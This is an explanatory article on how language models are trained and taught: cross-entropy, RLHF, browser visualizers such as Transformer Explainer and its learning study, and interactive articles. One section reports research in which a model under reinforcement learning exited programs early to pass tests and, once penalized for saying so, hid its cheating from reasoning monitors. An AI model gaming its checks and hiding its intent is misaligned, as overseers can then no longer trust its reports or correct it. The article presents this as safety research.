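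cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Machine learning uses the natural logarithm, which only changes the unit. A loss of 0.69 is one bit, and 4.6 is 6.6 bits.

To compress text with a language model, a program can use arithmetic coding:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 among all the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
2. Keep the slice for the token that actually comes next.
3. Divide that slice in the same way for the following token, and continue to the end of the text.
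4. Store a number that lies inside the final slice.

If the model gives two tokens in a row probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the slice has a width of 0.125, and specifying a number inside it takes about 3 bits. Anyone with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text. Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that for long texts this method comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum for that model. Lowering the pretraining loss is therefore the same as making the model a better compressor of its training text.

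### Why only the true probabilities minimize it

Suppose 80 percent of texts with a certain beginning continue with "Paris" and 20 percent with "the". The average loss depends on the model's probabilities as follows.

| Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "the" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Overconfidence is costly here because the rare "the" then adds a loss of 4.6. The proof that 0.8 and 0.2 are the best choice takes one line. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p for each token gives

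Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is the entropy minus the cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy is never below the entropy. The two are equal only if q matches p for every token.

A different loss could be lowest at the wrong probabilities. If the loss were 1 − p, giving "Paris" a probability of 1 would give an average loss of 0.2, while the true probabilities would give 0.32. The squared error from the digit lessons is lowest at the true probabilities, but it works badly with softmax. Suppose there are only two tokens and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.01. The derivative with respect to that token's score is then −0.99 for cross-entropy but only −0.04 for squared error, so the model would learn very little from its most confident mistakes.

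The "true" probabilities here are frequencies in the training text. If most documents on a subject repeat a misconception, a model minimizes its loss by repeating it about as often.

### Is compression intelligence?

Sanderson's first lesson describes an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran with his wife, Betty, around 1950. Shannon had her guess a passage from a book one letter at a time. He wrote a dash when she was right and the correct letter when she was wrong. An exact copy of Betty could have restored the passage from this reduced version, because she would have made the same guesses. Shannon later tested more people and counted how many guesses they needed for each letter. Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950* gives his estimate for English as about one bit per character.

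He (2026), in *tufazip*, built something close to a copy of Betty. The program, with a transformer as its only predictor, compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, including everything needed to restore the text. At 16 bits each, the transformer's 163 million parameters would take up about three times that space, so He stored only a small starting model of 4.33 megabytes. The transformer keeps learning while it compresses the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning while it restores the text.

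This is a good test of learning because it counts the size of the model, so a program gains nothing by moving the text into its parameters and has to find regularities. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* makes a similar argument about people, who forget most details of their experience but keep categories that help them with new problems. Ordinary pretraining is a weaker test because its loss ignores the size of the model, so a model can also lower the loss by memorizing passages.

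According to 量子位, Sanderson warns against equating compression with intelligence, since ZIP compresses files well and nobody believes that it thinks. The more careful claim is that intelligence includes the ability to find predictable structure.

He planned a third part, but it does not seem to have appeared. As of mid-November 2026, the newest lesson on 3Blue1Brown's home page was one from October 16 about the future of mathematics. The two published lessons make a strong case that predicting and compressing text are the same task, but they leave open how much of intelligence that task covers.

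### The lesson that chapter 7 announced

At the end of chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun wrote that the next chapter would mainly cover training. They mentioned the loss for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as developers use more parameters, data and computing power. The 2026 lessons cover the loss. Chapter 7 now leads to the lesson on cross-entropy, which leads to a guest video on AI images, so the series still seems to have no full lesson on RLHF or scaling laws.

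The short introduction calls RLHF "just as important" as pretraining but gives it only a few sentences. It describes workers flagging unhelpful or problematic predictions and making corrections that change the parameters. It doesn't mention that, in practice, another model does most of the grading, so a student could easily picture people correcting the model one answer at a time.

The common browser tools can't fill this gap because they run GPT-2, which had no such later training. If someone types a question, GPT-2 may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

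### From text predictor to assistant

The first step after pretraining is usually instruction tuning. People write good answers to many kinds of requests, and the developer continues training the model on these conversations with the same cross-entropy loss. The model still imitates text, but the text now shows an assistant answering questions.

RLHF then uses comparisons, since it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Workers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

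probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the worker's actual choice, so it is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B.

Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model:

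score − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model gives a helpful answer, which scores 2, 20 percent of the time and an evasive answer, which scores 0, 80 percent of the time. The best new probabilities are proportional to the old ones times e^(r/β), where r is the score. The helpful answer's probability rises to 65 percent with β = 1 and to 93 percent with β = 0.5.

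These steps can matter more than a model's size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied them to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original model with 175 billion.

A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as math problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. Reinforcement learning then doesn't need a reward model. In one common method, the model writes, say, 16 solutions, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If 4 pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing solutions are 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The update makes every token in a solution more or less likely in proportion to that solution's difference from the average. If all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from.

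Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, so the model can discover methods its developers never thought of, including some that may exploit the checker.

### A model that skipped its tests

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe a case from OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests. It learned to make the program exit before all the tests had run, which still earned the reward. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and often stated there that it intended to cheat.

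In another experiment, the researchers added a penalty for such statements to the model's reward. With enough training, the model stopped revealing its intentions but continued to cheat, so monitoring its reasoning was no longer useful.

Someone who knows only about pretraining would struggle to explain this behavior. Programmers rarely publish solutions that quit before the tests run, so a model that only imitated human code would seldom write one. Reinforcement learning made the trick common because the reward depended on the test results rather than on whether the code worked. For safety students, reinforcement learning is probably the most important omission in the explainers, since a model can learn to game its grader even if nothing in the pretraining text suggested that trick.

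### Does a chatbot only predict the next word?

After all this training, the model still gives every token a probability and the program still draws one token at a time, but the probabilities no longer mean the same thing. After pretraining, a probability of 80 percent for "Paris" is an estimate of how often such a text continues with "Paris". Reinforcement learning then changes that number according to which answers earned a reward, whether or not it remains a good estimate.

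OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows this effect on multiple-choice exam questions. The probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were correct before the later training, but matched much less well afterwards. A student who treats a chatbot's token probabilities as reliable estimates of correctness may therefore trust them too much.

The word "only" is misleading even for pretraining, because it describes the task but not its difficulty. Completing the mystery novel from the attention lesson may require working out who the murderer is, and the loss doesn't limit what the model computes to do so.

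### Explainers that cover the later stages

Karpathy's lecture, about three and a half hours long, is a good next step. More than half of it covers what happens after pretraining, including instruction tuning, hallucinations, reinforcement learning, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the advantages and drawbacks of RLHF. He describes an instruction-tuned chatbot as a simulation of the people who wrote the example answers, which is more accurate than calling it a simulation of the internet.

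He also explains why developers can't run RLHF indefinitely. In his example, a model learning to write jokes about pelicans improves at first, but eventually produces nonsense such as "the the the" that the reward model gives a top score. Such nonsense is an adversarial example for the reward model, like the altered images that fool an image classifier. A checker for math answers is harder to fool, so reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can continue for much longer. The OpenAI case shows that these checkers can have bugs too.

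The lecture is for a general audience. It explains these methods mostly in words and diagrams and has no chapter on scaling laws. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 article by Lambert, Castricato and colleagues, gives the formulas and covers the reward model and the penalty for moving away from the original model. The article predates the widespread use of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so it works best alongside the lecture. A student who has already watched the 3Blue1Brown chapters can skip Karpathy's introduction to neural networks and start at the chapter on the move from pretraining to post-training.

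## Transformer visualizers that run in the browser, and a test of what they teach

After watching the lessons, students can check their understanding on a working network without writing code. Several web pages show what a network computes at each step. The questions a student can answer with each page depend on what the page lets them change.

### What the user can change

TensorFlow Playground, one of the oldest of these tools, gives the user the most control. It trains a tiny network from scratch on orange and blue points in a plane, and the user chooses the data, the number of layers and neurons, the nonlinear function and the learning rate. Suppose one color forms a cluster, the other forms a ring around it, and the network receives only the two coordinates of each point. Without a nonlinear function, the network can't separate the colors, no matter how many layers it has. With ReLU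 and a few neurons in one hidden layer, it usually learns to separate them within seconds.

CNN Explainer, from a lab at Georgia Tech, runs a small convolutional network that sorts photographs into ten categories. Users can supply their own photograph, click on a neuron and watch its grid of weights slide across the image, but they can't retrain the network.

Brendan Bycroft's LLM Visualization is a three-dimensional model of a transformer that users can rotate and zoom. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) explains that it shows a network of about 85,000 parameters putting six letters in alphabetical order. Weights are blue and the values computed from the input are green, according to *GPT Visualizations*, so beginners can see which numbers training has fixed. The page also displays three larger models for comparison, including GPT-3, which has about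 two million times as many parameters as the letter-sorting network. Users can't enter their own input, so they can follow how the network sorts one sequence but can't test it on another.

luma.gl's *Inside a Transformer* offers a choice of prompts and ten stages to scroll through, including some on training. It doesn't run a model, so it can illustrate an explanation but can't contradict it.

Transformer Explainer, from the same lab as CNN Explainer, runs GPT-2 on any text the user types. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it the only online visualization tool for learning about transformers that does this in real time. That claim seems too strong, because in *Perplexity* the software developer Simon Willison describes an earlier GPT-2 visualizer by Linus Lee that also ran entirely in the browser, though it may not have been meant for teaching.

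Users of Transformer Explainer can't change a weight or switch off an attention head. They can find a head whose attention pattern fits a theory, but they have to write code to test whether the model depends on that head.

### Following a sentence through GPT-2

The first time someone opens Transformer Explainer, the browser downloads GPT-2 small, the version with 124 million parameters. Five prepared examples work while it loads. One text that Cho and colleagues use is "Data visualization empowers", and a student can follow it from left to right:

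1. The program splits the text into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Clicking on the embedding step displays each token's number in the vocabulary, its embedding and its position vector. The two vectors have 768 numbers each, and their sum goes into the first layer.
2. The user picks one of 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, and one of the 12 heads in that block. The tool displays only one of the 144 heads at a time.
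3. Clicking on the attention step plays an animation of the head's calculation. Queries are blue, keys are red, and their dot products form a purple 4 × 4 grid. The program scales the grid, masks it and applies softmax. Ten of the 16 entries survive the mask, and hovering over an entry displays its value.
4. The MLP layer expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks it again. Clicking on the path between two vectors animates the matrix multiplication that connects them.
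5. The last step lists the most likely next tokens, with their scores and probabilities. Clicking "Generate" adds one of them to the text, and the calculation starts again.

This is enough to test several claims from the lesson on attention. For example, because of the mask, adding a word at the end of the text should not change any attention weight between the earlier words in any of the 144 heads. A student can check this by typing the longer text and comparing the weights.

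Looking for an induction head is harder. The student could type "The cat sat down. The cat" and go through the heads until one strongly links the last "cat" to "sat". One match could be a coincidence, so the student could then type a list of unrelated words twice and check whether, for each repeated word, the same head attends to the word that followed it the first time.

This search would have failed in the tool's first release, which displayed only the first head of the first block, because an induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer. Instructors told the makers that the idea of many heads and blocks remained abstract, so the makers added buttons for moving between them.

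### Temperature and sampling

Next to the "Generate" button are the sampling controls, which determine how the program chooses a token from the model's scores. The temperature T divides every score before softmax:

probability of a token = e^(score/T) / sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens

For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the slider has this effect:

| Temperature | Scores after division | Powers of *e* | Probabilities |
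|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 54.60, 7.39, 1 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 2.72, 1.65, 1 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

At temperature T, a token whose score is 1 higher than another's is e^(1/T) times as likely to be chosen. That is 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.6 times at 2. The top token gets almost all the probability when the temperature is close to zero, and all tokens become about equally likely at very high temperatures.

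The effect of temperature compounds over a longer text. If the model had these same three scores at every step, the chance of drawing the top token ten times in a row would be 24 percent at a temperature of 0.5, 1.7 percent at 1 and 0.1 percent at 2. Each unlikely token becomes part of the input for the next prediction, which is why text written at a high temperature can drift off topic.

People often call temperature a creativity setting, a description that Transformer Explainer is meant to correct. Division by temperature happens after the last layer has finished, so moving the slider doesn't change any embedding, attention weight or score. A student can confirm this by watching the attention grid. The correction doesn't always succeed. In the tool's user study, one participant praised the chance to see "how much creativity I want it to have."

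The other two controls remove unlikely tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens to choose from, so even very small probabilities can add up. If 50,000 poor choices had a probability of 0.000002 each, the program would draw one of them about once every ten tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens in the table would remain, and their probabilities would rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

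Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. This set depends on the temperature, because the tool applies the temperature first. With p = 0.85, one token remains at a temperature of 0.5, two at 1 and all three at 2. Under top-p, raising the temperature therefore lets in more candidates as well as evening out the probabilities, while under top-k the candidates stay the same.

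### The study with 90 novices

Transformer Explainer has had a large audience. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *TRANSFORMER EXPLAINER*, counted 125,000 users, and Georgia Tech (2026) reported more than 563,000 by the end of March 2026. These counts don't measure how long people used the tool or what they learned.

The makers ran a preliminary study in which 145 people tried both the tool and an ordinary blog post. The tool was preferred by 74 percent, and they rated it higher for enjoyment and were more willing to recommend it. These preferences don't show that people learned more from the tool. Some participants had trouble getting started, so the makers added a guided tour, a 20-page text card that highlights the relevant part of the screen.

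The main study, which Cho and colleagues presented in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, tested learning directly. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only those who were interested in how text-generating AI works but said they didn't understand it. They randomly gave each person one of three resources:

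- Transformer Explainer, with the guided tour
- *The Illustrated GPT-2 (Visualizing Transformer Language Models)*, a popular blog post with static diagrams
- 3Blue1Brown's videos on transformers

The researchers cut off-topic material from the blog post and the videos so that either took about 30 minutes to get through. All participants could study for up to 45 minutes, then took the same multiple-choice quiz without access to the material. Two of its seven questions were about attention. The others covered how a transformer generates text, its overall structure, tokens and embeddings, the purpose of the MLP layer, and the effect of temperature and top-k.

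The final sample had 30 people per group. Those who used the tool answered 73.3 percent of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, significantly more than either other group. The paper gives the other two averages only in a chart, but reports that the video group's accuracy was as low as the blog group's.

The reported p-values allow a rough estimate of the gap. Each group gave 30 × 7 = 210 answers. If these were independent, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, and the p-value of 0.021 corresponds to a gap of at least two standard errors. The true standard error is probably larger, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right. So the tool's advantage was probably between 10 and 15 points, or roughly one question out of seven.

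Participants in the video group rated their understanding about as high as the tool users did, even though they scored lower, which is the most worrying result for anyone who assigns 3Blue1Brown as preparation. One of them rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted to not remembering the details when the quiz came. Three others suggested adding quizzes or activities to the videos.

This fits earlier findings. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) cites studies in which explainer videos led learners to overestimate how much they had understood, and the calculus students in Bos and Wigmans's sessions overestimated how effective the animations were. But Cho and colleagues compared group averages on two different scales. They could have measured overconfidence by asking all participants to predict their own quiz scores.

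Tool users did worse on the MLP question than on most others and also rated their understanding of this topic lower. Cho and colleagues note that only this topic lacked dedicated interactive elements, and they conclude that interaction is closely tied to learning. But "Why add an MLP layer after attention?" may be a harder question. The tool also has an interactive view for embeddings, yet the paper reports no significant advantage on that question. The weak MLP result is a problem either way, because the MLP layers contain nearly half of GPT-2 small's parameters and probably play a large part in recalling facts.

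### How far to trust the result

The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they could show that the tool was better but not that it was worse. For the same data, a two-sided test gives a p-value about twice as large. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

| Result in favor of the tool | Compared with | One-sided p | Two-sided p (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole quiz | Blog | 0.021 | 0.042 |
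| Whole quiz | Videos | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| Question on overall structure | Videos | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Questions on attention | Blog, videos | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| Question on temperature and top-k | Blog | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Self-rated understanding | Blog | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Rating of the learning experience | Blog | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Rating of the learning experience | Videos | 0.033 | 0.066 |

The main result holds, but only narrowly. The results for single topics are weaker than they look, because the researchers compared the tool with two alternatives on six topics, and so many comparisons make it more likely that at least one is significant by chance.

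The exclusions could matter more. The researchers dropped 38 of the 128 participants for failing questions about their resource, rushing through the quiz or spending five minutes or less on the material. They don't report how many of the 38 came from each group. Each resource had its own check questions, such as one about the range of the temperature slider, so one check may have been harder than another.

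A made-up example shows how this could create a difference. Suppose two groups of 40 people learn equally well and would both average 65 percent on the quiz. If a hard check removes ten people who average 45 percent from the first group, the remaining 30 average (40 × 65 − 10 × 45)/30 = 71.7 percent. If an easier check removes ten typical people from the second group, its average stays at 65 percent. The first group's resource then appears almost 7 points better, even though it taught no more. Scores for all 128 people would help rule this out.

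The makers of the tool also designed and ran the study. Three instructors, two of them coauthors of the paper, identified the learning objectives and helped review the quiz. The tool's guided tour covers token-by-token generation, the overall structure, embeddings, attention, the MLP layer and output probabilities, in the same order as the objectives behind the quiz. The researchers say they asked only about ideas that all three resources cover, but the tool's users had a text organized around those objectives.

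This makes it hard to say why the tool did better. In written comments, 26 of its 30 users named interactivity as one of the most helpful aspects, but they rated the guided tour highest of its features, and the tour is partly a well-organized text. Testing a version with the tour but no live model would show how much the experiments with GPT-2 contribute.

Participants took the quiz right after studying, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later or whether they could apply what they had learned to a new problem. The researchers deliberately left out detailed math questions. The quiz also didn't measure whether the tool makes people less likely to see AI as humanlike or to accept its answers uncritically, as Georgia Tech hopes it will.

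The study supports adding a short quiz and some time with the tool to a reading group that assigns the 3Blue1Brown videos, but it doesn't support dropping the videos. It tested a shortened version of them on paid novices, and no group used both the videos and the tool.

### Residual connections as a side detail

Transformer Explainer treats some parts of the model as "auxiliary": residual connections, layer normalization, activation functions (the nonlinear functions in the MLP layers) and dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. It shows each residual connection as a line and the others as dots. Users can hover over any of them for an animation or a brief explanation. Instructors had told the makers that these parts could overwhelm beginners.

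Interpretability researchers see the residual connections differently, treating the residual stream as the main path through the model, with the layers attached to it. *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. The 2025 paper on the tool even credits the idea of data flowing through a transformer to Elhage and colleagues, whose framework is built around the residual stream.

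In GPT-2, each block makes two additions to the running vector x:

x → x + attention(norm(x))

x → x + MLP(norm(x))

Each layer adds its output to the vector, but a student who overlooks the "x +" might think that the output replaces the vector. Suppose the vector is (3, 1), the attention layer outputs (1, 1) and the MLP layer outputs (0, −1). The result is (3, 1) + (1, 1) + (0, −1) = (4, 1), but this student would expect (0, −1). If someone switched off a layer, the rest of the sum would still reach the next block, but the student would expect the model to lose everything.

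Researchers use the same sum to calculate how much each component contributes to a prediction. If the output matrix's row for "Paris" is (1, 2), then, leaving normalization aside, the original vector contributes 3 + 2 = 5 to the token's score, attention contributes 1 + 2 = 3 and the MLP layer contributes −2. The total is 6, which is also the dot product of the summed vector (4, 1) and (1, 2). A related method, the logit lens, applies the output matrix to the running vector after each layer to show how the prediction develops. This works only because all the layers add to the same vector, so it would make little sense to a student who thinks each layer starts afresh.

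Normalization is easier to leave for later, but it affects these calculations. For the vector (1, 2, 3, 6), the program subtracts the average, 3, and divides by the standard deviation, 1.87, which gives (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). It then applies a learned scale and offset. The vector (2, 4, 6, 12) gives the same result, so the length of the running vector doesn't affect a layer's input. A layer's influence therefore depends on what earlier layers have added. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 2 by 27 degrees, but turns one of length 10 by only 6.

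Treating the activation function as auxiliary may also have contributed to the weak results on the MLP question. Without the function, the layer couldn't act as the AND gate in the Michael Jordan example. A student who has seen the function only as a dot would struggle to explain what the layer adds.

The makers still had a good reason to simplify. Even with these parts in the background, users rated the tool's clarity only 3.07 out of 5 on average, the highest of the three resources. No quiz question specifically tested residual connections, so the study can't show whether leaving them in the background caused misunderstandings.

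Students who plan to read interpretability papers can fill the gap with Oakland University's *Transformer Block*. It instead goes through a single block one step at a time, with a separate step for each of the two normalizations and two residual additions.

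## How interactive articles work and what they cost to make

Transformer Explainer pairs a written tour with a model that the reader can run. Bret Victor, an interface designer, had argued for this kind of combination years earlier. In *Explorable Explanations*, Victor (2011) complained that someone reading a book cannot check a doubtful claim on the spot. One of his examples analyzes a California ballot proposal to charge car owners an extra $18 a year to fund state parks. The reader can drag the $18 up or down, and the sentences below change to show the effects, including whether the parks could stay open.

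Another example explains an audio filter. Readers who drag its settings can see that one of the formulas is only an approximation, because the filter's real peak moves away from the predicted position. The formula is fairly accurate at some settings, so an author could have hidden the error, even by accident, by drawing a static figure at one of them.

Victor thought authors still have to guide readers rather than leave them alone with a set of controls, and that the text should make sense to someone who never uses the controls.

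Chris Olah, who later led the research on InceptionV1's neurons, brought a similar approach to machine learning on his personal blog. In a 2014 post, readers could watch several methods flatten images of handwritten digits into two dimensions. Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, became the founding editors of Distill, which officially launched in March 2017. In the launch announcement, steering committee member Michael Nielsen (2017, *Distill*) wrote that Distill's readers would be "users" who change models, try out hypotheses and immediately see what happens.

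In a 2024 postscript, Victor recommends Distill but says people now use "explorable explanation" for almost any article with interactive pictures. He had meant a written argument whose facts, assumptions and calculations the reader can inspect and edit. Most Distill figures are more limited. In the momentum article, for example, readers can change the settings of a training method but not the function it minimizes.

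### What the momentum sliders reveal

Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Momentum also keeps a running total of past slopes, z, and moves each parameter w according to that total:

z ← βz + gradient

w ← w − αz

The step size α is the learning rate from the digit lessons, and β sets how much of the old total to keep. With β = 0, this is plain gradient descent. On a long, even slope, z builds up to the gradient divided by 1 − β, so with β = 0.99 the steps eventually become 100 times as large as in plain gradient descent.

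In *Why Momentum Really Works*, Goh analyzes momentum on a bowl that curves more steeply in some directions than in others. If the curvature λ is 1 in the steepest direction and 0.01 in the flattest, the steepest direction limits the step size to 2/λ = 2, the threshold from the edge of stability. Even just below that limit, the error in the flattest direction shrinks by only about 2 percent per step.

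The ratio of the two curvatures, here 100, is the condition number κ. The table compares the two methods at their best settings. The last column assumes that z starts at zero.

| | Factor per step | With κ = 100 | Steps to cut the error to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) | 0.98 | about 345 |
| Momentum | (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) | 0.82 | fewer than 60 |

35 steps would be enough if every step, including the first, multiplied the error by 0.82. Momentum takes longer because it overshoots at first, and Goh points out that these settings are guaranteed to be the fastest only in the long run.

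The β slider shows that more momentum doesn't always help, though the usual picture of a heavy ball rolling downhill might lead a student to expect that it does. In a direction where αλ is 0.01, the error shrinks by 1 percent per step without momentum, and eventually by 10 percent per step with β = 0.81. With β = 0.99, the parameters swing back and forth like a weight on a spring with too little friction, and the swings shrink by only 0.5 percent per step, which is slower than with no momentum.

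A printed figure could show these three cases if the author thought to include them, but a slider lets students find the best value themselves and raise the step size until training diverges. Divergence begins at αλ = 2 without momentum and at αλ = 2 + 2β with it, so momentum allows steps up to nearly twice as large.

### Clusters that mean nothing

The other article is *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016). t-SNE is a method for drawing a two-dimensional map of points from a space with many dimensions, keeping close neighbors together where possible. Researchers often use such maps to look at the vectors inside a network. The main setting, perplexity, is roughly a guess at how many close neighbors each point has. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on data whose true structure they knew.

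| Data | What the map can show |
|---|---|
| Two clusters, one spread out 10 times as widely as the other | Two clusters of about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, one pair 5 times as far apart as another | Three equally spaced clusters, if the perplexity is below 50 |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Distinct clumps, if the perplexity is 2 |

The first error arises because t-SNE adjusts its measure of distance to the local density of points, which expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. The second error depends on the perplexity setting. A perplexity of 50 reproduced the distances well when each cluster had 50 points, but none of the values the researchers tried worked with 200 points per cluster.

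The random points are the most worrying case. They contain no clusters, but someone who adjusted the perplexity until structure appeared would choose the map with the clumps. Readers of a paper that printed only this map would have no reason to doubt it.

Much of this argument would work on paper, because Wattenberg and colleagues present it with rows of maps made at different settings. The interactive playground also lets readers try other shapes of data and watch each map form. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma have since proved that a t-SNE map doesn't always show how strongly the data cluster or how extreme the outliers are, so experimenting with the sliders can't make the maps fully reliable.

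### How many readers use the controls

A slider can only help readers who move it. Gregor Aisch, who used to make graphics for the New York Times, measured how many readers clicked a prominent button in a couple of the newspaper's graphics from 2015, and about 15 percent did. He describes this in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics* to correct a widely repeated claim that 85 percent of the newspaper's online readers ignore interactive graphics. The readers who didn't click may well have studied the graphic.

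Conlen (2021), in *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, provides more detailed data. His dissertation includes logs of more than 50,000 visits to three articles, which recorded every change that readers made to a control. These are the results for readers on desktop and laptop computers:

| Article | Popular controls | Neglected controls |
|---|---|---|
| Musical rhythms | 85 percent played the rhythms, typically 16 times | Only 54 percent used the links in the text that also played them |
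| Dimensionality reduction, including t-SNE | The typical reader pointed at 4 of the artworks used as data | The typical reader never moved the slider |
| Tuning a guitar | The typical reader plucked a string 22 times | 14 percent played the example of beat frequencies and 2 percent adjusted it |

Readers used the controls that were central to an article and mostly skipped the optional ones. The second article, which is closest in subject to Distill's, had discouraging results. Only about 5 percent of readers switched between moving the slider and looking at individual artworks, which is how they would have learned what the slider did. Half of the desktop visits lasted less than two minutes.

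These were casual visitors who mostly came from social media, so students with an assignment would probably behave differently. The logs also don't measure what anyone learned.

There is little direct evidence on whether interactive articles help people learn. Fred Hohman, Conlen and colleagues reviewed about sixty interactive articles in a 2020 Distill paper, which is also a chapter of the dissertation. Most of the studies they cite tested a single technique, such as asking readers to predict something or giving them a short quiz, rather than a whole article. In one kind of New York Times chart, readers draw how they think a line continues before they see the real data. Hohman says in a Storybench interview, *How interactive, visual storytelling helps readers better retain information*, that this technique moderately improves how much people remember. The trial in which novices learned more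 from Transformer Explainer than from videos or a blog post is unusual because it compared complete resources.

Aisch gives a different reason for including controls that few people use. His team added party names and exact results to a chart of European elections, visible only to readers who pointed at a bar. Enthusiasts from many countries checked the numbers and found so many mistakes that the newspaper had to publish a record number of corrections. This kind of checking is close to what Victor wanted, and the corrections also helped readers who never pointed at a bar.

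He and Conlen both warn against hiding anything essential behind a click. In the dimensionality reduction article, 41 percent of the desktop readers who reached the end never opened the descriptions of the other algorithms.

### Where the work goes

Conlen writes that making an interactive article is closer to building a website than to writing a blog post. He and Hohman helped found an online magazine, The Parametric Press, to publish such articles. For its five-article first issue, they accepted ideas instead of finished drafts, then spent four months helping the authors develop them, including with code, design and editing.

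The explanation itself can take a long time to develop, even without interactive controls. Sanderson needed about two months, from April to June 2026, to turn his plan for one lesson on cross-entropy into the first part of a series. Both figures measure calendar time rather than hours worked.

Each design usually has to start from scratch, because a diagram for momentum doesn't help explain t-SNE. Goh thanks Carter for completely redesigning many of his interactive figures and making the page run faster. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay on why Distill was hard to sustain, Oderinwale (2025) says that each piece needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a specialist in the subject.

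Even small changes to an interactive article can take a lot of work because the article is programmed. To correct a sentence in the 2020 review, an editor had to copy the source code, install the software it depends on and edit HTML files.

The model behind a figure must also be fast. For a slider to feel smooth, the browser should redraw the figure about 60 times a second, which leaves 17 milliseconds for each calculation. Goh's bowl is easy to compute because a short formula gives the error after any number of steps. Standard t-SNE needs far more computation because it compares every pair of points at every step. With 500 points and 5,000 steps, it makes over 600 million comparisons, and ten times as many points would require about 100 times as many.

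Download size is another problem for language models. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small is about 250 megabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters is 16 gigabytes. Most people wouldn't wait for a 16-gigabyte download, so a student who experiments in the browser usually uses a small or old model.

Testing has to cover different browsers and screen sizes as well as the content. Conlen noticed that a group of readers tried to play the guitar and then did nothing else, and he suspects that an audio problem in Chrome had silenced it for them. Many features of the three articles were missing or static on phones, where the typical visit was between a quarter and half as long as on a computer. As for the content, one of Goh's reviewers found two substantial errors in the manuscript, and a reader later found another in an equation.

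Interactive figures can stop working within a few years of publication because browsers keep changing. The Parametric Press therefore archives a complete copy of each article, which readers can download and replay without the original website. Archiving doesn't fix an article's mistakes or update its content.

### Tools that save programming

Several free tools reduce the work:

- Distill's page template takes care of the layout, equations, footnotes and citations. The authors still have to make the figures.
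- D3, a JavaScript library, links data to shapes on a web page, so that a program can redraw a chart when the numbers change.
- Manim turns a program into a mathematical animation. Sanderson began writing it as a side project while finishing his studies at Stanford.
- Idyll, which Conlen helped create, connects text, controls and figures through shared variables. An author could define β once and link it to a slider and a plot, and Idyll would update the plot whenever a reader moved the slider.

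Idyll comes with ready-made sliders, buttons and charts, and undergraduates have used it to make good articles about algorithms. Unusual figures still require writing JavaScript. A later tool, Fidyll, produces a web page, slides, a PDF and a video from a single file. This also helps with upkeep, since the PDF is likely to outlast the interactive version.

Manim produces ordinary videos, so turning one into an interactive lesson is a separate job. In *About the Channel*, Sanderson credits three interns from 2021 with creating written and interactive versions of his videos.

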